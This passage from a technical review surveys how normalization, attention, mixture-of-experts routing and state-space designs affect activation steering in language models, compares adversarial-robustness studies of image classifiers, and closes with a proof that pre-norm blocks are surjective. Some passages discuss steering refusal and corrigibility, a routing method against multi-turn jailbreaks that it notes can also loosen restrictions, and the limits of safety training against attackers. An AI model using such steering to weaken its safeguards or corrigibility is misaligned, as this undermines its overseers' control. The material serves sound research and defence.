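Apart from the learned scale, the next block receives the sum rescaled to length $\sqrt d$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+\alpha v) = \sqrt d\;\frac{h+\alpha v}{\|h+\alpha v\|}$$

The steering vector's share of the result therefore depends on the length of the vector it is added to. The table shows this for a steering vector of length 16 in 4,096 dimensions, at right angles to the token's own vector. The second token has the same root-mean-square size as the earlier example in which one entry is 3,000.

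| | Ordinary token | Token with a massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square size | 1 | 46.9 |
| Length before steering | 64 | 3,002 |
| Change in direction | 14° | 0.3° |
| Length of the steering part after RMSNorm | 15.5 | 0.34 |

These figures come from arithmetic, not from measuring a loss of control. The second token is usually the first in the text, and a developer may not need to change it.

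Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, give the strength needed to reach a chosen direction. If $v$ has length 1, $c$ is its cosine similarity to the token's vector $h$, and $\gamma$ is the cosine similarity the developer wants, then

$$\alpha = \|h\|\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

The required strength is proportional to the length of $h$. Reaching a similarity of 0.3 from a right angle takes a strength of 20 for the ordinary token and 944 for the other.

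Aparin and Gaintseva also measured how much these lengths vary in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, three quarters of the way through the layers. In the six Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the length was 126–479% of its mean across all prompt tokens, largely because the first token's vector is so long. It was 6–9% across the last tokens of different prompts, and 11–16% across generated tokens in the five instruction-tuned models. A single steering strength should therefore suit most of the text these models write, even though it barely changes the first token's vector.

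More generally, a steering strength that works in an early layer may be too weak in a late one, because activation vectors in pre-norm models tend to get longer with depth. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An added vector also loses influence as later blocks add their outputs, unless those outputs point in the same direction.

### Very large strengths

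Too much strength damages the output, and a simplified model shows how. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a model without normalization. They assume that each context has its own freely chosen vector, that each concept corresponds to a separate group of tokens, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Steering then changes the probability of token $z$ in context $c$ as follows:

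$$p_\alpha(z\mid c) \propto p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the positive examples minus its average in the negative examples. Suppose a developer steers towards joy and only three tokens are possible.

| Token | $M$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 1% | 11% | 41% | 86% |
| "happy" | 1 | 9% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
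| "the" | −1 | 90% | 51% | 9% | 0% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths. A moderate strength can therefore favour the concept while leaving some variety, but a high strength leaves only a few words. They also prove that the average loss rises with the square of the strength when the strength is small, so even gentle steering makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

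Normalization changes what happens at the extreme. In a pre-norm transformer, every later block receives a normalized input, so its output stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. The final normalization then divides by the total length, and the logits approach a limit:

$$\text{logits} \to W\,\mathrm{Norm}(\pm v) \quad\text{as}\quad \alpha\to\pm\infty$$

The matrix $W$ contains the output vectors of all tokens. The prompt no longer appears in the formula, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the user wrote. The model's loss also levels off because the logits stop changing.

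Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, the largest with several billion parameters, and twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. The concept's presence in the output usually followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. The exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

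A developer can't tell from the limit how much strength is too much for a particular model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates or no longer depends on the prompt, then searching below it for the strongest effect at an acceptable loss. A model with longer vectors would reach that point at a higher strength, so strengths are hard to compare between architectures.

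### Direction and length

Since RMSNorm discards a vector's length, a concept should be readable from its direction alone. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with simple classifiers for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Across seven models and four datasets, classifiers that used only the direction scored within one percentage point of those that used the whole vector. Classifiers that used only the length scored 45–58%, close to guessing.

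They then rotated each token's vector until it had a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector, and either kept its original length or increased it by 20%. The table gives averages. A perplexity ratio of 2 means steering doubled the perplexity.

| Target similarity | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Task score, original length | Task score, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
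| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that direction controls the concept and length controls stability. The table supports this mostly at steering strengths too high for practical use. At a similarity of 0.7, length makes a large difference, but perplexity is at least 83 times its normal value. At 0.3, steering achieves most of its benefit and the extra length hardly matters.

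They suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information. Normalization offers a simpler explanation. For a block $F$ and a length factor $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(\beta h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(\beta h))\big) = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \tfrac1\beta F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\big)$$

The first block after the change gets the same input at either length, but its output makes up a smaller part of the stream when the vector is longer. Making the vector 20% longer has the same effect as shrinking the outputs of all later blocks by a sixth. This could help if those blocks respond badly to an unusual input, although Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this explanation.

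Developers can avoid the dependence on length by rotating the vector instead of adding to it. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized vectors within a plane that contains the steering direction, so the user sets an angle instead of a strength. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) point out that the formula used for this rotation does not quite preserve length, and they link the distortion to unstable text in models below 7 billion parameters. Their version produced stable text in eight models, but it also steered fewer layers, so the corrected length may explain only part of the improvement.

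### Side effects through attention

Some developers steer the queries inside attention heads instead of the residual stream. Adding a vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ to a query changes the score of token $s$ by

$$\Delta z_s = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Adding the same amount to every token's attention score doesn't change the softmax output, so this kind of steering works only by moving attention from some tokens to others. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that it often moves attention away from tokens the model needs. In one example, a model steered towards seeking power was given a mathematics problem that stated the price of a pizza, and it said the price was missing.

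In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that would shift attention from these tokens to the rest. They apply it to the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of the behaviours they steered was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, which is scored from 1 to 4. The other columns show accuracies averaged over all the steering tasks.

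| Method | Corrigibility | Following instructions | Science | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Protecting attention to these tokens prevented most of the damage while barely weakening steering. With 16,000 tokens of context, accuracy at finding a hidden fact fell from 97.8% to 72.6% under ordinary query steering, but only to 88.2% with SKOP. Luo and colleagues chose the strength that maximized each steering score, so a developer who steered less strongly would see smaller losses. SKOP also identifies important tokens by attention alone, so in a head with an attention sink, it would treat the first token as important even if that token contributes almost nothing to the output.

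At least for refusal, steering the residual stream works mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, rather than where they attend. Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B while keeping parts of the attention computation as they were without steering. Freezing all attention weights reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, whereas freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%.

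The attention formula helps explain this. When a developer adds the same vector at every token, its direct contribution to a head's output is

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_{s\le t}\frac{a_{ts}}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_s+\alpha v)}\Big)\,W_{OV}(\gamma\odot v)$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is RMSNorm's learned scale and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The attention weights affect the size of the contribution but not its direction. If the token vectors have similar lengths, the weights hardly affect the size either, because they add up to one.

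Attention sinks are an exception. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a first token with a root-mean-square size of 46.9 and the rest on tokens of size 1, the sum in brackets falls from about 1 to 0.12, so by this arithmetic the head would pass on only about an eighth as much of the steering vector. Gated attention largely removes sinks but wouldn't necessarily pass on more, because a gate near 0.1 shrinks the contribution by a similar amount. The gate also depends on the steered vector, so steering could open or close it.

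Cheng and colleagues measured how much of the change in refusal survived when they froze the attention weights, but not whether freezing them protected other abilities, so steering could still cause side effects through attention. The result may also be specific to refusal, since a behaviour that depends on finding the right passage in a long text could rely more on where heads attend.

### Steering in other architectures

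Gemma 2 normalizes both before and after each block. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the length of the last prompt token's activation vector varied much more in Gemma 2 9B (52.7% of the mean) than in the Llama and Qwen models (6–9%), and that finding suitable steering strengths for Gemma took a much wider search. They attribute the variation to Gemma's normalization. This is plausible, since with such variation a fixed vector would turn some prompts much further than others, but Gemma also differs in training data and in many other ways. Steering still works in this family, as Cheng and colleagues changed refusal about as reliably in Gemma 2 2B as in the other two models they tested.

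In mixture-of-experts models, steering can also target the router scores that decide which experts process each token. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from these scores whether the model will show a certain behaviour, then uses that network to find a few experts to favour or suppress. Router scores vary in scale between layers, much as activations vary in length in the residual stream, so the method scales each adjustment by the typical spread of scores in its layer.

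Because the router in a mixture-of-experts model selects only some of the experts, the model's response to steering is partly all-or-nothing. Suppose the router picks two experts and the top three scores are 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. Adding 0.2 to the lowest score doesn't change the selection, but adding 0.4 does. By steering the routing in seven models, te Lintelo and colleagues raised the average success rate of a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks from 52.5% to 83.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3%. In another test, steering models not to take sides on political questions raised the share of neutral answers from 31.8% to 75.4%. The same technique can also loosen a model's restrictions. These results show that routing is a useful point of control, but the study included no conventional models, so it doesn't show whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to steer.

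State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size state that they update at each token. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations in seven such models by a constant, which raised benchmark scores by 8.27% on average. In the smallest Mamba model, they multiplied 668 of 768 dimensions by 2 or 5. This is closer to amplifying most of a layer than to adding a direction for one behaviour, so it is weak evidence about controlling traits such as honesty or refusal. Mohan and colleagues mention earlier work that applied contrastive steering vectors to Mamba.

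Their other measurements suggest that interventions in Mamba may have broad side effects. Disturbing the selected activations raised Mamba's perplexity on all nine types of factual prompt they tried, by 46% to 475%. In a transformer of similar size, the changes in perplexity ranged from a 45% fall to a 22% rise.

The linear layers in hybrid models could respond differently to steering. A steering vector added to every token contributes about the same amount to a softmax head's average however long the text is, but it could build up in a linear layer's running sum unless decay or a later normalization limits it. This follows from the formulas, and none of the studies above tested it.

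### Training data and the choice of concept

Even within one model, steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced these labels in the examples used to build the vectors.

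Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This is a good reason not to attribute every steering failure to architecture. But both models come from families that use RMSNorm, so their agreement can't show that normalization is unimportant.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat to study whether properties of the examples could predict unreliable steering. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced vectors with different directions but similar success. Braun infers that steering fails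 when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Architecture might influence that representation, but the study can't show how because it tested only one model.

A small part of a steering vector can cause much of the harm. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) identified directions in which a slight change to the vector greatly changes the model's output. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours, at three layers each. The part of the vector along these directions made up only 1–5% of its squared length, but steering with that part alone moved 53–100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. Removing it from the vector improved open-ended text in all 25 comparisons.

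A rate of 53% is barely worse than chance, so "against you" overstates the weakest cases. Azizi and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to later layers amplifying small changes, but they did not separate the effects of the normalization, attention and feed-forward blocks in those layers. Future work could check whether the sensitive directions overlap with the outlier dimensions, because a small change to a dimension that controls RMSNorm's divisor also affects every other dimension.

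### The missing matched ablation

None of these studies trained models that differ only in gating or normalization and then compared their steerability. The evidence that architecture affects steering therefore comes from formulas, interventions within single models, and comparisons between finished models.

A direct test could start from matched models with and without gated attention or GatedNorm, like those Qiu and colleagues built to study outliers. Sun and colleagues' models would add a comparison between plain pre-norm and sandwich normalization. Researchers would need to train each version with several random seeds and the same instruction tuning. They would then build steering vectors for many behaviours, since results for one concept may not carry over to another. For each behaviour, they would use the same examples in every model.

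Researchers would have to compare the models at equal changes in activation direction, because the same steering strength changes direction by different amounts when vector lengths differ. For each model, they could measure the intended effect, the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite effect, and the damage to general ability and long-context retrieval. Steering the first token in some runs but not others would show whether massive activations affect how well steering works.

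GatedNorm's effect on steering is hard to predict. Smaller outliers should let one steering strength work across more tokens and layers. But GatedNorm also lets the network learn to scale down each entry of a block's input, and it might scale down the steering vector as well.

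## Activation functions, batch normalization and adversarial robustness in image models

Research on image classifiers includes a long series of matched ablations, which steering research lacks. Since about 2019, researchers have trained networks that differ only in their activation function or normalization and then attacked them. Most of these were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Many of the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how conclusions about a component changed when other groups trained the networks differently.

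### Small-perturbation attacks and adversarial training

In a small-perturbation attack, the attacker may change each pixel value only slightly. For weights $\theta$, image $x$, correct label $y$ and loss $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each value is typically 4 or 8. The simplest attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and, in one step, moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each value within the limit.

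Tiny changes to an image can add up because it contains many values. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.02 or −0.02. Changing each value by 8/255 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.03, but choosing the worst direction for each value shifts it by 1.9.

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer attacks the current network and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

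$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack, and standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable. Several early defences seemed to work only because they gave attackers useless gradients, and better attacks soon broke them. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks introduced in 2020.

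### ReLU and smooth activation functions

Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, which can make both gradients misleading. If a neuron's input is −0.01, the slope is 0, so no gradient passes through that neuron to the attack, even though an increase of 0.02 would activate it. Parametric Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, has a slope of 0.48 at −0.01 and 0.52 at 0.01.

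Xie, Tan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), using ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and ImageNet photographs. They trained with the one-step attack, which takes little compute, and tested with 200 steps of PGD. In three of the runs, they kept ReLU in the network but used the smooth slope when computing gradients.

| Function | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
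|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for finding attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SiLU (Swish) throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Better gradients alone raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points, which is good evidence that ReLU's corner interfered with training. Extra computation was less effective, as using two attack steps with ReLU added only 0.6 points and doubling the length of training lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. But smoothness can't explain the whole 9.3-point gain from SiLU, because Parametric Softplus, which is also smooth, reached only 38.7% robust accuracy when used throughout.

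Curvature might account for the difference. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured it by the maximum second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU. They drew on an earlier result that treats the classifier's score as locally quadratic. Let $c$ be the score's distance from the decision threshold, $g$ its gradient and $\nu$ its largest curvature with respect to the image. When $g$ points in the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest change that flips the decision has length

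$$\|\delta^*\| = \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

When $c$ and $\|g\|$ are both 1, this length is 0.83 for a curvature of 0.5 and 0.5 for a curvature of 4. Activation functions with high curvature tend to increase $\nu$, although Singla and colleagues offer this as intuition but do not prove it.

The experiments used a stronger ten-step attack during training and a smaller network, ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the ReLU network resisted attacks on 82.5% of its training images but only 49.3% of test images. With SiLU, the figures were 56.2% and 48.9%. The gap shrank from about 33 points to about 7, but only because the SiLU network did worse on the training images.

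On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, SiLU's final robust accuracy was 24.3%, against 18.8% for ReLU. The ReLU network had been more robust earlier in training and then overfitted. When Singla and colleagues selected the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, ReLU scored 25.9% and SiLU 25.8%. SiLU's benefit was therefore to remove the need to stop training early. Leaky ReLU, which has a corner but a non-zero slope on both sides, also prevented overfitting when its two slopes were similar, so preventing overfitting didn't require a smooth function.

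### The 2022 re-test

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained more than 1,200 networks to study how architecture affects robustness. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured some activation functions by using the same weight decay for all of them, so they tuned it separately for each function. With basic adversarial training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), smooth functions then did no better than ReLU in most cases. With a stronger recipe that used 400 epochs and averaged the weights over time, SiLU, a smooth function, again did better than ReLU.

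The smooth functions also required exempting batch normalization's learned scale and shift from weight decay. These parameters set the size of the activation function's inputs. Judging from the formulas, the exemption may matter because Swish is almost a straight line near zero, so weight decay that shrinks its inputs could make the whole network more nearly linear. A smaller scale doesn't change ReLU's shape, because halving its input halves its output.

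The same algebra helps interpret a more recent study. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the steepness $\alpha$ of a Swish-like function:

$$f_\alpha(z) = z\,\sigma(\alpha z) = \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathrm{Swish}(\alpha z)$$

The maximum second derivative is $\alpha/2$. Robust accuracy peaked when this derivative was between 4 and 10, well above the value for ordinary Swish. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

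| Function | Maximum second derivative | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| Swish-like, tuned | 7.0 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

The peak appeared in the same range with another network, two other training methods and CIFAR-100. But each setting had only one training run, and ELU's poor result shows that curvature alone doesn't determine robustness. Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature limits what the network can express. However, the formula shows that a network with ordinary Swish can produce the same outputs as one with the steeper version if its weights are larger before the activation and smaller after it. So the difference must come from which weights training finds, and a different initialization or weight decay might move the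 peak.

Comparing ReLU with SiLU across the studies shows how much the result depends on the training set-up.

| Study | Data | Training | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | One-step attack | 33.0% | 42.3% |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Ten-step attack | 49.3% | 48.9% |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Ten-step attack | 18.8% | 24.3% |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Ten-step attack, best checkpoint | 25.9% | 25.8% |
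| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | DAJAT, a method with extra data augmentation | 51.4% | 48.1% |

The same substitution gained 9.3 points in one study and lost 3.3 in another. The studies also differ in network and dataset, so the training method isn't the only possible reason for the different results. But in the two CIFAR-100 rows, which come from the same training runs, the choice of checkpoint alone removed a 5.5-point advantage.

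### Batch normalization without adversarial training

Batch normalization was long a standard part of convolutional networks because it makes training faster and more stable. Unlike LayerNorm and RMSNorm, which treat each vector separately, it rescales each channel, the output of one filter, using its mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over a whole batch of images:

$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+c}}+\beta$$

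Here $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the network uses running averages of the means and variances, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without batch normalization. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) extended the comparison to more networks. None of the networks in either paper had adversarial training.

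| Study | Data and network | Standard accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| Galloway and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16 (top five answers) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 32.8% → 22.0% |
| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2% → 95.6% | 29.2% → 9.2% |
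| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6% → 76.5% | 28.0% → 19.5% |

Batch normalization improved standard accuracy and reduced robust accuracy every time, so a developer who measured only standard accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. This consistency across datasets and networks is some of the strongest evidence that a component chosen for capability can weaken a safety property. Removing batch normalization is not a sufficient defence, though. When Benz and colleagues allowed every pixel value in ImageNet images to change by 1 out of 255, ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 2.2% without batch normalization and 0.5% with it.

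### Fragile features or mismatched statistics

Benz and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to fragile features, which are patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the image. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A faint texture in an animal's fur could be useful but fragile, while the animal's overall shape would be harder to alter. On this account, batch normalization raises standard accuracy by helping the network learn more of these fragile features. In their experiments, networks without batch normalization had difficulty learning from a dataset that contained mainly fragile features.

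Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, instead propose that batch normalization reduces robustness through a mismatch in statistics. The running averages come from ordinary images, but an attack shifts the channel values, so the network normalizes attacked images with the wrong mean and variance. When they replaced the running averages with the statistics of the attacked test batch, without retraining, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4% to 19.0% on ImageNet. These gains are large, but they depend on having a whole batch of attacked images. One altered image among many ordinary ones would hardly change the batch's statistics.

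Two other results are evidence against mismatch as the main cause. Benz and colleagues also tested layer, group and instance normalization, which compute statistics separately for each image and so don't use running averages. All three lowered robust accuracy in all seven combinations of dataset and network. With layer normalization, ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 17.4%, lower than with batch normalization.

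Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, adjusted only the batch normalization layers of an ordinary ResNet-20, using adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, and then tested the model with AutoAttack.

| What they adjusted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% |
| Means and variances | 0.1–0.4% |
| Learned scales and shifts | 14.7% |
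| Both | 29.5% |
| The whole network, by adversarial training | 41.6% |

Correcting the statistics alone did almost nothing. Also learning new scales and shifts, which make up only 0.15% of the network's parameters, gave most of the benefit of full adversarial training, though standard accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.3%. Walter and colleagues suggest that the new scales turn off some of the fragile features. The fragile-feature account therefore fits more of the evidence on ordinary training, but mismatched statistics can still add to the problem.

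### Batch normalization within adversarial training

Mismatched statistics matter more when a developer trains on both clean and attacked images. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer ResNet this way on ImageNet and got a robust accuracy of 20.9%. Training on attacked images alone raised it to 39.2%. Training on the mixture with separate batch normalization layers for each kind of image reached 38.3%, so the clean images themselves were not the obstacle. Xie and Yuille conclude that one set of statistics can't describe both kinds of image well. Separate layers are awkward to use, though, because the right layers for a new image depend on whether it has been altered, which isn't known in advance.

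*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoided that choice by using a ResNet-50 without normalization layers. With the same kind of training mixture, standard accuracy rose from 59.3% to 74.1% and robust accuracy from 13.6% to 23.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing normalization, because the new network also rescales its weights to keep training stable.

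Huang and colleagues nevertheless found that batch normalization gave higher robust accuracy than group, layer or instance normalization in their adversarially trained networks, but they didn't test a network without normalization. Benz and colleagues saw little effect from batch normalization during adversarial training on their measure of feature robustness, which compares the loss gradient before and after a small change to the image. Adversarial training already discourages fragile features, so batch normalization may promote them less. The large losses of robustness in ordinary training therefore don't show that batch normalization is a bad choice for developers who use adversarial training.

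### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Early studies found them more robust than convolutional networks. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many of these findings to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. Under controlled conditions, convolutional networks matched or beat transformers against strong attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites studies in which transformers had no inherent advantage when both kinds of network were trained the same way.

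There is some evidence on the other side. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) examined which spatial frequencies trained models rely on and concluded that vision transformers tend to use more robust features. It acknowledged, however, that the best convolutional networks can be about as robust.

Methods developed for convolutional networks may not suit transformers. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that every adversarial training method tested did worse on ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, and attributes this to noisy gradients. Vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth activation function, so if this explanation is right, smoothness doesn't guarantee good gradients.

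*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the broadest recent comparison, used adversarial training to adapt 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters to six small datasets. It tested each network on clean images, three kinds of attack, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had the highest average accuracy at 66%, while the best medium-sized network averaged 55%. How the researchers adapted the networks mattered even more. With 5 epochs of training instead of 50, the best average was 41%, and training only the final layer gave 43%.

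The TRADES training loss, which penalizes a network for classifying the clean and attacked versions of an image differently, improved convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference to attention-based ones. The networks also differed in pretraining, so the study is better evidence about which available model to choose than about the effect of attention itself.

Details outside the main layers can also affect robustness. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traced the sensitivity of one family of vision transformers, CLIP, to random noise mainly to how it rescales pixel values before the first layer. The study did not test deliberate attacks.

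### Architecture compared with training and data

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a rough comparison of how architecture, size, training and data affect robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They redesigned the blocks of a standard network, WRN-28-10, and changed the balance between depth and width. The new network had about half as many parameters.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
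| Redesigned network, basic training | 51.7% | 54.4% |
| Standard network with seven times as many parameters, basic training | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Stronger training, standard network | 51.7% | 57.5% |
| Stronger training, redesigned network | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| 500,000 extra images, redesigned network | 59.4% | 63.7% |

The redesign improved robustness more than a sevenfold increase in model size did, but only about half as much as stronger training did. Some of these figures come from different papers, so small differences between the gains mean little. Huang and colleagues argue that architecture can matter as much as the choice of adversarial training method. This is plausible when the methods differ only in their loss, but the stronger training also runs for longer and uses data augmentation.

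The redesign's benefit also depended on the training loss. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it gained 5.2 points with plain adversarial training, 2.8 with TRADES and 1.7 with MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images. A developer who tested the redesign only with plain adversarial training would have expected about three times the gain it gave under MART.

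## Architecture and adversarial robustness in language models

An attacker who alters an image can usually change each pixel only slightly, but someone attacking a chatbot can write any prompt. It would therefore help if an architecture made some outputs impossible to produce from any input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that pre-norm blocks can't do this, at least when the attacker can choose the block's input vectors freely.

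A function is surjective if every output has at least one input that produces it. A pre-norm block computes

$$g(x) = x + f(N(x))$$

Here $f$ is the attention or feed-forward computation and $N$ is the normalization. In practice, LayerNorm divides by $\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}$ instead of $s$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$, often about $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. To reach a target $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ that satisfies $x = y - f(N(x))$. The proof that one exists takes three steps:

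1. The length of $N(x)$ has a fixed upper limit. Since $f$ is continuous, the length of $f(N(x))$ also has a limit, $M$, whatever the input.
2. The function $F(x) = y - f(N(x))$ therefore never returns a vector longer than $\|y\|+M$, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself.
3. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point $x = F(x)$, so $g(x) = y$.

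The proof holds for any weights, so safety training can't change the result. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the proof works equally well with RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh. The same reasoning covers sandwich normalization and gated attention, because the block only has to add a bounded amount that varies continuously with the input. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception, since their output can jump when the router switches experts.

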